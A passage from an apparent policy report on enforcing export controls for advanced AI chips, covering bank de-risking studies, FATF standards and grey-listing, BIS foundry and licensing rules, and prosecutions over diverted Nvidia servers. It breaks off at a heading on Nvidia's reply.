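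A bank's report on an innocent customer can lead the bank to close the account. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Understanding Debanking* points out that a bank may be fined hundreds of millions of dollars if it keeps an account open and the customer proves to be a criminal, so each report gives the bank more reason to close the account. Under its guidance, BIS may respond to a report on export evasion by sending the bank more information. If that information gives the bank knowledge of a violation, BIS expects the bank to stop servicing the goods and, if necessary, close the account.

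### Asking 5,000 banks for an account

The trading company needed its own bank account to pay for the servers. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, tested how banks treat companies like it. They set up a dozen shell companies and emailed about 5,000 banks, including every headquarters bank on SWIFT's list and a sample of branches. Each bank received three requests for a corporate account, three months apart.

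The companies differed in how risky they looked under FATF standards. Those in Australia and New Zealand were the low-risk baseline. Others were in the United States, Britain, two tax havens (the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles) and two countries with a reputation for corruption (Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh). A trust and an unfinished company in Pakistan suggested a risk of terrorist financing. Half of the emails contained only the basic request. The rest added statements about international standards, penalties, reputation or domestic law, or insisted that the owner's identity stay secret. The researchers also varied the reward by stating that the company had recently done more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million in business. All of this was true, because the companies existed and the sums came from the owner's research projects.

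A bank complied if it offered an account but required proof of the beneficial owner's identity, and did not comply if it offered one and had not asked for that proof even after repeated questions. It could also refuse to offer an account or ignore the email.

Banks sent 3,532 replies to 15,563 requests, a response rate of 22.7%. Caution probably does not explain most of the missing replies, because about 75% of the banks had also ignored an earlier, harmless inquiry. The researchers telephoned 95 of the banks that had not replied and could not get through to most.

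Risk made little difference to the replies, although requests from Pakistan and requests for secrecy led to more refusals and fewer offers of accounts, whether or not the bank asked for proof of identity. Companies in tax havens met with less compliance than the baseline companies, although the rules call for more scrutiny of them. Requests from corruption-prone countries showed no significant difference in refusals or compliance. The size of the business did not change any of the results. Of the banks that asked for identity documents, about a third did not say that the documents had to be the owner's, so an employee's passport might have been enough.

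The researchers had described the experiment to 116 scholars of international political economy, who predicted many more and much larger differences than appeared in the results.

The researchers tested three theories, whose results they summarise in Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Banking bad?*, an account of the later journal article:

- **Expected utility.** Banks weigh risk against reward, as in the decision rule for a single sale. This theory fits poorly, because banks hardly reacted to risk and did not react to reward at all.
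- **Behavioural economics.** Bankers react to risk and reward, but with predictable biases. Some results fit, but the theory would in some cases predict larger effects.
- **Institutional routine.** Banks follow "organizational scripts", which are standard procedures that staff apply to every applicant. This theory may explain why banks reacted to neither risk nor reward.

The evidence for routines is only suggestive, because the experiment observed what banks did and not how they decided. Findley, Nielson and Sharman have also softened their conclusion. They called banks "remarkably insensitive to risk" in the working paper, but "moderately responsive", with small effects, in the abstract published with their replication data.

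The lack of any response to reward seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that profits matter. Both findings could be right if pressure for profit influences which routine a bank adopts and its staff then apply that routine to everyone who writes in.

For technology blacklists, the most worrying result is that banks responded to risk by refusing applicants instead of checking them more closely. Refusal stops some front companies, but it also turns away honest applicants from the same country, and a front company registered in New Zealand would have had little trouble opening an account. However, the experiment did not follow payments after a bank opened an account, and a bank might look harder at a new customer that suddenly sent $30 million to a server maker.

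### When correspondents withdraw

Large banks can avoid many of these problems by closing the accounts of foreign banks. Suppose a New York bank earns $40,000 a year from a small bank in Sarajevo, and a proper annual review of that bank and its customers costs $60,000. The New York bank will close the account even if it is sure the small bank is honest. Every exporter that relied on the small bank for dollar payments has to find another route.

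Borchert and colleagues measured what happens to such exporters. They focus on the years after June 2014, when US authorities fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for violating sanctions on Sudan, Cuba and Iran. The bank had set aside only $1.1 billion, and other banks took the fine as a sign of stricter enforcement against financial crime in general. In a survey of 91 local banks in 28 economies, 37% said the main reason for losing correspondent banks was that the business did not justify the cost of due diligence, and 32% named stricter enforcement. Only 3% named weaker demand from customers.

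The researchers asked banks in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey when they had lost correspondents, and mapped the banks' branches. They then compared exporters in towns with a branch of a bank that had lost a correspondent with exporters in towns where no bank had yet lost one. They paired each affected firm with one in the same country and industry that had similar exports, assets and productivity. The final sample had 23,751 firms.

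In the year of the loss, affected firms were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export than similar firms elsewhere. After four years the gap was 35.2 points. Export revenue was 53% lower after two years, counting firms that had stopped exporting. Firms eventually sold more at home, but not enough to replace the lost exports. After four years they employed 11.8% fewer people.

The comparison is fair only if the two groups of firms would otherwise have developed in the same way. The researchers' main method found similar trends in both groups before the loss, though a second method found small differences. The size of the long-run effect is less certain than its direction. IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), a column by Borchert and De Haas, gives later estimates that link each firm to its main bank instead of its town. The chance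 of exporting fell by 5.2 percentage points at first and by 19.8 points after four years, when export revenue was 57% lower. Some firms closed, and the effects were worst for small and young firms, which found it hardest to change banks.

The damage also appears in national trade figures. Among 17 countries in the region, those that had lost many correspondent banks had export growth about 8 percentage points lower, and import growth 24 points lower, than those that had lost few or none.

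Tougher enforcement sometimes does less harm. Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume (2026) find in *The Weight of Compliance* that stricter US enforcement against money laundering made small banks shrink in the counties most exposed to it, but large banks expanded. Total credit fell no more there than in other counties, and small businesses grew. American borrowers had other banks to turn to, whereas many exporters in emerging Europe could not easily replace a lost dollar correspondent bank.

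The European study shows what exporters lose once banks withdraw, but not how likely a technology blacklist is to make banks withdraw. The banks in the study were responding to the enforcement of all financial-crime rules at once, backed by multibillion-dollar fines. A bank can screen payments for the few thousand names on the Entity List without abandoning a country, and it is liable only for violations it knows about. The risk of withdrawal would grow if governments punished banks heavily for missing front companies, since banks would then have to investigate their customers' customers. That kind of expense drove correspondent banks out of emerging Europe, and if it did so again, most of the firms that suffered would have nothing to do with AI chips.

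When global correspondent banks withdraw, payments can also move out of the American government's reach. Borchert, de Haas and colleagues report in *How the Withdrawal of Global Correspondent Banks Hurts Emerging Europe* that the share of local banks that found it difficult or impossible to get dollars rose from 7% in 2013 to 26% in 2019. Some turned to new correspondents in Austria and Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Russian route began to close as well. One banker told GTR that some banks in the former Soviet region had relied on a Russian bank for their dollars, "and now that access has been terminated".

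## The Financial Action Task Force: how states make banks enforce

The trading company's local bank and the New York bank that handles its dollars are under different national laws, but both laws follow international standards set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The G7 countries set up FATF in 1989 to keep drug traffickers' money out of banks, and in 1990 they adopted the forty recommendations it had drawn up. FATF added terrorist financing to its work in 2001 and proliferation financing (the funding of weapons of mass destruction) in 2012. According to Mothership (2026), a Singaporean news site, FATF has 40 members. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, describes FATF as a 65-person body in Paris.

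### Pressure without a treaty

FATF's standards are not a treaty, and FATF cannot fine a government or a bank. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2020), in *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry*, describe the standards as the start of a chain that runs from an international body through states to firms. With the reaction of markets added, it has six steps:

1. FATF's members agree on a standard, such as a duty to find out who owns a corporate customer.
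2. Governments write the standard into national law.
3. National regulators inspect banks and penalise those that break the law.
4. Experts from other countries review each country's laws and how well they work.
5. FATF publishes the names of countries with serious weaknesses.
6. Foreign banks and investors become more cautious about those countries, which gives their governments a reason to reform.

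Banks therefore appear twice in the chain. A government makes its own banks check their customers at the third step, and foreign banks pressure that government at the sixth.

### What the standards ask of banks

Recommendations 6 and 7 cover targeted financial sanctions, under which countries must require banks to freeze without delay the money of parties listed for terrorism or proliferation, and to give them no more. Recommendation 7 covers only proliferation sanctions imposed by the UN Security Council, so a Malaysian bank can comply with it fully without checking the Entity List.

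Under Recommendation 10, which covers customer due diligence, a bank has to verify who the customer is, establish who ultimately owns or controls it, understand what the account is for, and watch for transactions that don't fit (de Koker and Casanovas, *'De-Risking', De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services*, 2024). Since 2012 FATF has required a risk-based approach, with stricter checks on riskier customers and the option of simpler ones where the risk is low. Each bank decides which checks are enough. The exception is UN proliferation sanctions, which every bank must apply in full, however low its risk.

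Recommendations 24 and 25 require governments to make sure officials can get accurate, up-to-date information on who owns companies and who is behind trusts. The recommendations don't require a register that exporters can search.

### One country's evaluation

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a working paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, describes how FATF conducts its reviews, which it calls mutual evaluations. A team of about five experts, including specialists in law, finance and policing, studies the country's documents and then usually visits for ten working days. At least 27 weeks later, FATF's members discuss the team's report at a plenary meeting, which has the final say on its contents.

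The report grades the country on how well its written law meets each of the forty recommendations (technical compliance) and how well its system achieves eleven goals in practice (effectiveness).

In FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026), the country did much better on paper. It was fully compliant with 24 recommendations, largely compliant with 14 and partially compliant with two. On effectiveness, it got the second-highest grade, "substantial", for seven goals and "moderate" for the other four. It did not get the top grade for any. These four areas matter most here:

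| Area | Law on paper | Effectiveness | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' checks on customers | Compliant | Substantial | Banks understood their duties, but penalties were low for the size of the firms |
| Money laundering cases | Compliant | Moderate | 11,189 investigations in five years, but only 682 people prosecuted |
| Company ownership | Partially compliant | Moderate | A central register that officials can search, but with largely unverified information |
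| Proliferation sanctions | Largely compliant | Moderate | A strong legal framework, but few measures to reduce the risk, given Singapore's exposure |

The second row shows why FATF began grading effectiveness. Singapore's money laundering law got the best possible grade, but most of the people sentenced were low-level "money mules" who let criminals use their accounts, not the people running the schemes.

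Few of the suspicious-activity reports that banks file lead to an investigation. Singapore's financial intelligence unit passed on about 11% of the reports it received, and about 17% of those led to a new investigation, or roughly one in every 50 reports received.

Singapore relies on the agents who form companies to check who owns them. In the email experiment described earlier, FATF's grades barely predicted how carefully such agents checked owners, but FATF did not yet grade effectiveness. The effectiveness grades it has since added may predict behaviour better, but they depend on interviews, statistics and case studies, not on undercover tests.

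After an evaluation, a country goes onto one of three tracks. According to Mothership, Singapore is on regular follow-up, the best of them. The worst is a review by FATF's International Cooperation Review Group, which can end in a public listing.

### The grey and black lists

FATF updates its two public lists every February, June and October. The grey list names countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses by agreed deadlines while FATF monitors them. It does not restrict any transaction. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper (Kida and Paetzold 2021), counts 78 countries that were on the grey list at some point between 2000 and 2017.

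Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are currently on FATF's black list. FATF asks all countries to impose countermeasures, such as limits on financial dealings, against Iran and North Korea, and to apply stricter due diligence to Myanmar.

In October 2026 FATF took Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list. Vietnam stayed on it, and FATF put the country on notice for slow reform, according to Ghosh and Strohecker's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (2026). FinCEN told American banks about the changes the same day and, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), said they should consider FATF's position when they review their policies. After such a notice, a New York bank can still do business with a Vietnamese bank, but it has a reason to spend more on checking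 it, which may make the relationship unprofitable.

### Does listing drive money away?

The political scientist Julia Morse calls the reaction of banks and investors "market enforcement". In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she argues that the lists give markets credible information about risk, and that countries competing for capital then have to respond. She compared how much a country's banks owed abroad when the country was listed and when it was not, controlling for economic conditions such as growth and inflation.

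The effect of listing is hard to separate from other influences on capital flows. FATF lists countries because their institutions are weak, and investors may avoid them for the same reason. Interest rates, commodity prices and credit ratings also matter, and choosing the wrong control variables can produce the wrong answer. To choose theirs, Kida and Paetzold used lasso, a machine learning method that selects the most useful variables from a long list.

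Lagarda and Verastegui used a related method and also looked for a sudden drop in the quarter when FATF published its decision. They argue that many banks' software raises a country's risk rating only after publication, so a drop at that point is more likely to come from the listing than from problems investors already knew about. They found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points of GDP.

The main estimates of the effect of grey-listing differ widely:

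| Source | Sample | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse | 39 countries (10 listed), 2010–2015 | Money flowing in through banks | Down 15–16% |
| Kida and Paetzold | 89 countries, 2000–2017 | All capital inflows | Down 7.6% of GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86 countries (45 listed), mostly 2005–2022 | Bank and capital inflows | Down 1.3–2.6% of GDP |

The last two rows compare quarterly flows with quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $20 billion a quarter, the IMF estimate implies a loss of about $1.5 billion a quarter, and the newer estimate implies a loss of $260 million to $520 million.

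Other research has found smaller effects or none. Kida and Paetzold cite Kudrle, who found little systematic effect on bank flows in 38 tax havens, and Farias and de Almeida, who found that foreign direct investment in Latin America and the Caribbean fell by only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points of GDP. Kida and Paetzold also report that in SWIFT records from 2004 to 2014, grey-listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments from abroad but showed no consistent change in the number they sent.

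Lagarda and Verastegui point out that results also depend on which countries are in the sample. Morse's estimate, for example, covers only 10 of 47 listed countries because the others lacked data on the control variables. Without those variables, all 47 can be included, and the estimated fall shrinks to less than 3%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Dropping the control variables barely changes the result for the original 10 countries, so the difference comes mainly from which countries are included.

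FATF's lists might matter less to banks than governments suppose. Banks already consult many other lists, including the European Union's own list of high-risk countries. They can also buy risk profiles of individual customers, which are far more informative than a customer's nationality.

Grey-listing probably reduces inflows, since the newest study finds a drop with two different methods. But its estimate is at most a third of the IMF's 7.6% of GDP, so a government that plans for a loss as large as the IMF's figure is probably overestimating the danger. Both studies measure only formal channels, and Kida and Paetzold found signs that a little of the missing money had moved to informal ones.

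Lagarda and Verastegui found that countries recovered only 40–70% of their lost inflows after FATF removed them from the list. They suggest that banks are slow to rebuild correspondent relationships because doing so is expensive.

### From lost money to new laws

Morse also found that listing significantly increased the number of countries with laws against terrorist financing. Morse's *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022) explains that as foreign banks pull back, banks in the listed country lose business and lobby their own government for the laws that FATF wants. A finance ministry that ignores a FATF report may still respond to pressure from its country's largest banks.

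This can work even if the financial harm is small, because governments respond to the harm they expect. Industry groups and officials in the Philippines and Thailand, for example, pushed for reform because they feared being listed. Such reactions also make the harm harder to measure, because the countries with the most to lose have the strongest reason to reform before FATF lists them. Those that end up on the list may therefore have less at stake.

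### Why South African banks kept strict checks

FATF's pressure can also make banks stricter than their own country's law requires. In 2011 researchers led by the legal scholar Louis de Koker investigated a case in South Africa, where some banks kept full identity checks for a basic account aimed at people on low incomes, even though the law allowed simpler ones. The researchers interviewed bank compliance officers, then tested their findings in two workshops with compliance staff and regulators.

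They identified 14 reasons, which de Koker and Casanovas sort into five groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Binding law | Where a rule was unclear, banks designed procedures to satisfy every likely reading of it |
| Non-binding standards | Banks expected South Africa to tighten its law to meet FATF's standards |
| Business management | Changing forms and computer systems to allow simpler checks would be expensive |
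| The bank's own organisation | One strict procedure for everyone was easier to manage than several |
| Relations with the regulator | Officers thought the regulator would not tolerate mistakes |

Some of these reasons had little to do with the risk a particular customer posed. Senior managers turned flexible rules into fixed procedures because they did not trust branch staff to use discretion. Banks with foreign parents followed the parent's rules, and local banks copied foreign banks, especially British ones. Officers also worried about their own careers. One told the researchers that it is "right and desirable that banks should be conservative."

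The study is consistent with the later field experiment on banks, in which staff seemed to apply the same routine to everyone. It also supports several of Verdier's explanations for overcompliance, including legal uncertainty and the expectation of stricter rules. However, it relied on compliance officers' accounts of their own decisions and could not show how much each reason mattered. Officers may prefer to describe a strict policy as prudent, even if the bank did not want poor customers.

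The banks were right that outside pressure would continue. FATF put South Africa on the grey list in February 2023 and, according to New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2025), removed it in October 2025.

### FATF's response to de-risking

FATF has long opposed de-risking, and in 2016 it clarified that its standards do not require a correspondent bank to investigate its customers' customers. That should have made it cheaper for a New York bank to keep an account open for a small bank in Sarajevo. But the New York bank has more to fear from American prosecutors than from FATF, and BIS's 2024 guidance recommends checking customers' customers where appropriate.

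In 2021 FATF reviewed the unintended consequences of its standards and of the way countries applied them. It identified four: de-risking, the exclusion of poor people from banking, undue restrictions on charities, and violations of human rights, such as the right to a fair trial. It did not measure how much of each problem the standards had caused.

FATF changed its standards in February 2025. Recommendation 1, which sets out the risk-based approach, now requires measures to be "proportionate" to the risk, where it used to say "commensurate". More importantly, countries must now allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower. Before, they could choose whether to allow them. Regulators must also take account of what a bank has already done to reduce its risks, so that they do not push it into overcompliance. FATF published new guidance on financial inclusion in June.

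The South African study gives reason to doubt that permission and encouragement will be enough. The banks there already had permission, but it did not make new computer systems cheaper or compliance officers less afraid of the regulator. De Koker and Casanovas conclude that regulators who want fewer account closures should avoid reinforcing the causes of excessive caution and try to counteract them.

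FATF's evaluations can work against this advice. The Singapore report criticises Singapore for having no consistent way to identify low-risk cases that could justify simpler checks or exemptions, but it also finds that penalties for banks are too infrequent and too small. Singapore could respond to both criticisms by fining banks only for serious failures with risky customers. If it simply fines them more, banks have another reason to turn away customers they find hard to assess.

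### Wide adoption and uncertain results

About 180 countries and territories have committed to the same standards through FATF and nine regional bodies, without signing a treaty. About 96% of countries have laws against money laundering that meet or largely meet those standards. Few treaties with formal penalties have done as well, which is why some researchers see FATF as a model for governing AI.

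The effect on crime is much less certain. In 2020 Findley, Nielson and Sharman called the effectiveness of know-your-customer rules "essentially unknown", because governments had mostly judged it by reading laws. Their earlier experiment found many company agents ignoring the rules, and their later one found that banks respond only weakly to risk. Lagarda and Verastegui conclude that grey-listing is effective at putting pressure on countries, but stress that their results do not show whether it reduces money laundering. A country can get off the list by passing laws, training inspectors and opening more investigations, even if criminals move as much money as before.

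Poor countries bear much of the cost. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. In *A War Developing Countries Cannot (Afford To) Win*, Al-Jarani argues that the American-led campaign against terrorist financing, which borrowed heavily from laws designed for drug cartels, imposes requirements that developing countries cannot afford to meet. Allred and colleagues suggested that rich countries have often escaped similar pressure. *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, also warns that member governments are politicising decisions about whom to list.

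FATF has accepted part of this criticism. Since October 2024 it has prioritised richer countries and those with large financial sectors when deciding which to consider for the grey list. It considers the least developed countries only if they pose a significant risk. This change should spare some poor countries a loss of capital that would do little to stop crime elsewhere. The change also concentrates pressure on the financial centres where a front company is more likely to open an account.

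## Chip makers, distributors and server builders

The seller of the trading company's hundred servers knows far more about the order than the banks that handle the payment. The makers of the chips inside usually know less about the trading company than the seller does, because they sold the chips to someone else.

### From the chip designer to the end user

Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips but owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to a foundry (a contract manufacturer, such as Taiwan's TSMC), which makes the silicon. The foundry or a separate packager then joins the silicon to memory in a finished unit. Nvidia sells most of its chips to distributors and to server builders, such as Dell and Super Micro, which then sell to data centres or resellers.

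| Firm | What it normally knows | What it often does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | The designer's name and the manufacturing process | What the finished chip can do and who will buy it |
| Packager | What goes into each finished unit | Who will buy it |
| Chip designer | The chip's exact performance and the first buyer | Who buys from that buyer |
| Server builder or distributor | The order, the delivery address and the stated end user | Whether the stated end user is real, and where the servers go later |
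| Reseller | Who actually wants the servers | Sometimes nothing, because the reseller may be part of the scheme |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that this supply chain was "very complicated", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). That is a reasonable defence when an order reaches Nvidia through two other companies, but a weaker one for the largest buyers, some of whose data centres Nvidia has itself inspected. A designer whose chips are scarce can also require server builders to name the end user and allow inspections.

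### Checking an order before and after the sale

In an end-user statement, the buyer says who will use the goods, where and for what, and usually promises not to pass them on without permission. A front company will sign one as readily as an honest customer, so the statement is useful mainly because it gives the seller specific claims to check, and evidence against the buyer if those claims are false.

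In May 2025 BIS published guidance on preventing the diversion of advanced chips, with red flags specific to AI hardware. They include:

- The customer began buying advanced chips only after October 2022, when the controls on China started.
- The customer will not say whether the goods will stay in the country.
- The payment comes from a country or company that the end-user statement does not mention.
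- The data centre cannot show that it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers.

The first of these would flag the trading company, but also most honest newcomers, because the AI boom also began in late 2022. The last separates the two much better. An AI server with eight chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so a hundred of them need about a megawatt, plus cooling. A front company can put up a website in a day, but it will struggle to produce a genuine contract for a megawatt of electricity at the delivery address.

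A site visit after delivery can show whether the servers arrived and stayed. If the buyer has sent 40 of the 100 servers on to China and an inspector asks to see five picked at random by serial number, there is only about a 7% chance that all five are still there. But the inspector may find nothing wrong if the buyer chooses which machines to show or has put the missing servers' labels on other machines. To rule out false labels, the inspector has to switch the machines on and read the serial numbers stored in the chips.

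BIS also makes such visits, but it has so few officials overseas that it leaves most post-sale checks to the seller, who has already been paid and may want to sell more to the same customer.

### Why foundries could not tell what they were making

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC inside, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. Press reports traced the order to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. CSIS later reported, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million of these chips. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

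The same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which lawyers call the foundry due diligence rule. It explains why the older red flags had not worked. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of designs with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limit. A customer could also order silicon just under the threshold and have another company package it into something more powerful. Contracts sometimes barred the foundry from studying the design file, and a foundry that could read the file might still struggle to judge the chip's performance.

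The rule therefore relies on two things that firms in the chain can measure: the manufacturing process and the number of transistors. It presumes that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre process or a finer one is a restricted data-centre chip, which needs a licence, unless the foundry or packager can show otherwise. There were three ways to do so, and in November 2026 BIS closed two of them to designers in some countries:

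| How to overcome the presumption | Who vouches for the chip | Open to a designer in Singapore since November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| The designer is approved or authorised | The US government, with checks and reports by the foundry | Yes |
| The foundry packages the chip and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors | The foundry | No |
| An approved packager confirms the same | The packager | No |

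To become approved, a designer applies to a government committee, which considers the company's compliance record, its ability to prevent misuse of computing power and its relationships with other companies, according to WSGR, a law firm. Authorised status is a temporary alternative. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains that foundries supplying authorised designers have extra duties to investigate and report on them. The reports are quarterly, according to ArentFox Schiff, another law firm. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the deadline for approval applications to 31 December 2026. After that, an applicant can count as authorised for only 180 days.

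In June 2026 two senators, a Republican and a Democrat, asked the administration to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to The Star's *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers* (2026). The November change goes further. It applies to any designer based, or with its ultimate parent, in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a Korean trade press report, describes the target as Chinese-funded companies in Southeast Asia that keep each chip's transistor count below the threshold.

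The same report warns of lost business for Samsung's foundry and for Korean packagers, since six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean. Small designers without government approval were the main users of the two closed routes. A Malaysian start-up with a modest chip for cars, made on a 12-nanometre process, must now win approval from Washington or find a foundry willing to apply for a licence, even if nobody suspects it of anything. A foundry may decide that such a customer isn't worth the trouble, as banks did with small correspondent banks.

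### Licences for five more countries

The November rule also affects the trading company's order. Before 19 November 2026, the server maker could ship to an unlisted buyer in Malaysia without a licence from BIS if the buyer had no parent company in China and the seller had no reason to suspect diversion. Since then it has needed one. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. Other parts of the rule deal with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad.

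An official now has to approve the sale, but the seller still does much of the work. The rule requires chip exporters, foundries and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Chip exporters must therefore trace ownership even though BIS has suspended the Affiliates Rule, and they must ask about stakes below that rule's 50 percent threshold.

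The licence requirement does not apply to buyers with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the sales. This exempts American cloud companies building data centres in Malaysia, but it also gives other buyers a reason to pose as American. A CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned companies inside the United States had obtained advanced Nvidia chips, and that some then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A company with a Chinese parent should not qualify for the exemption, but the seller has to find out who owns the company.

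Smugglers may also move to a sixth country. BIS can add countries to the list, and it has threatened import restrictions and tighter export rules against governments that tolerate evasion. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on publication but is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, so its details may still change.

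### The Senate's inquiry into four chip makers

The most detailed public examination of chip companies' own compliance covers much cheaper products. In 2024 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, whose chips kept turning up in Russian missiles and drones. In a report that September, the subcommittee's majority staff criticised the companies for weak oversight of their distributors, including too few audits, and for doing too little to trace chips recovered from the battlefield. A second report, in December, criticised BIS for relying largely on firms' voluntary compliance.

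The companies said they opposed Russia's use of their products and followed the rules. They also had a harder task than Nvidia. Many of their parts cost a few dollars, sell by the million through distributors and go into washing machines as well as weapons. Some of the parts found in Ukraine may have left the factory years before the sanctions. An AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, has a serial number and needs a data centre. If weak oversight of distributors were the only problem, AI servers should have been much easier to control.

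Screening can fail even when a company's employees know who the buyer is. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. According to the Justice Department, employees of its Chinese subsidiary knew who the customer was and used another name for it. The screening failed because they deliberately entered a name that would not match the list.

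### Arrow's month on the Entity List

In October 2025 BIS put Arrow Electronics' Chinese trading unit on the Entity List. Arrow, an American company, is one of the world's largest distributors of electronic components. BIS said the unit had helped customers buy American parts later found in drones used by Iranian-backed groups. Arrow said it complied with the export rules.

Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单* (2025), a Chinese news article, reports that BIS let the unit resume normal trade after about ten days. On 10 November BIS took the unit off the list, along with six other names linked to Arrow. Those six names had appeared as aliases of Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong) Co., Ltd., a company that has no connection to Arrow and is still on the list.

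In October, a supplier that screened its customers would have had to stop shipments to the real Arrow's Chinese unit. Screening may still produce an alert on any Arrow company, because the remaining entry has almost the same name. The quick reprieve suggests that BIS did not want to cut off a distributor that so many manufacturers depend on. A small Hong Kong trader with the same problem would have fewer lawyers and less to offer BIS, and its suppliers would have less reason to wait for it.

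### Charges and guilty pleas

Federal prosecutors have brought several cases over Nvidia equipment since 2025. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reviews five of them, involving a total of 14 defendants. These cases have led to guilty pleas and judgments, but also to a ruling that excluded key evidence. Most of the details below are allegations.

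Prosecutors in Tampa say that a property company that had never completed a property deal bought chips bound for China. Prosecutors in Los Angeles describe shipments declared for Malaysia or Singapore, with papers that looked valid when the goods left. Exporting the goods to either country did not require a licence at the time. Prosecutors in Houston say that Nvidia's labels were replaced at a warehouse with those of a brand that did not exist. One defendant in the Houston investigation, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Justice Department said that they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

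The New York case is the most troubling for anyone who relies on companies to screen sales, because two of the three defendants, Wally Liaw and Steven Chang, held senior positions at the server builder Super Micro or its Taiwanese arm. Liaw is a co-founder, and Chang is a former general manager in Taiwan. The third defendant, Willy Sun, is a Taiwanese broker. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

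Super Micro's compliance team checked on the buyer in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers. The indictment alleges that these were dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. It also alleges that one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. Just before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and others allegedly altered the identifying labels on equipment. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

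| Defendant | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Willy Sun | Pleaded guilty to four counts on 12 November and agreed to give information and testimony if asked |
| Wally Liaw | Pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027 |
| Steven Chang | At large, and living in Taiwan according to prosecutors |

Sun's plea makes the government's account more credible, but it doesn't prove the charges against the other two. In Taiwan's own case, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 advanced Nvidia servers had entered China. If the other 56 stayed where they were supposed to be, an inspector who asked to see five of the 130 servers at random would have had about a 1 in 75 chance of missing the diversion.

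### How many chips have reached China

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. A 2025 CNAS study estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At $30,000 each, that would be about $4 billion. The range is wide because participants hide the trade, so the study relied on press reports, interviews and other indirect evidence.

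Later reports support estimates of a multibillion-dollar trade but don't make the figure much more precise. Ferreira's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (2026) covers one such investigation. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that the scale was still unknown after Huang's testimony in December 2026.

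Appel (2026), in *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales*, reports the House Foreign Affairs Committee's finding that Nvidia sold, with the Commerce Department's approval, at least 879,000 AI chips to companies linked to the Chinese military. That is about six times CNAS's estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024, although the two figures may cover different periods and types of chip.

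The government has also relaxed some restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a rule from January 2026, ended the presumption that the bureau (BIS) would deny licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China. BIS now considers each application on its merits, and exporters must certify, among other things, that there is enough supply for American customers. A compliance officer therefore has to refuse a Chinese front company the same model of chip that an openly Chinese buyer may be able to get with a licence, and that may make the refusal harder to defend to a sales team.

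### Nvidia's reply

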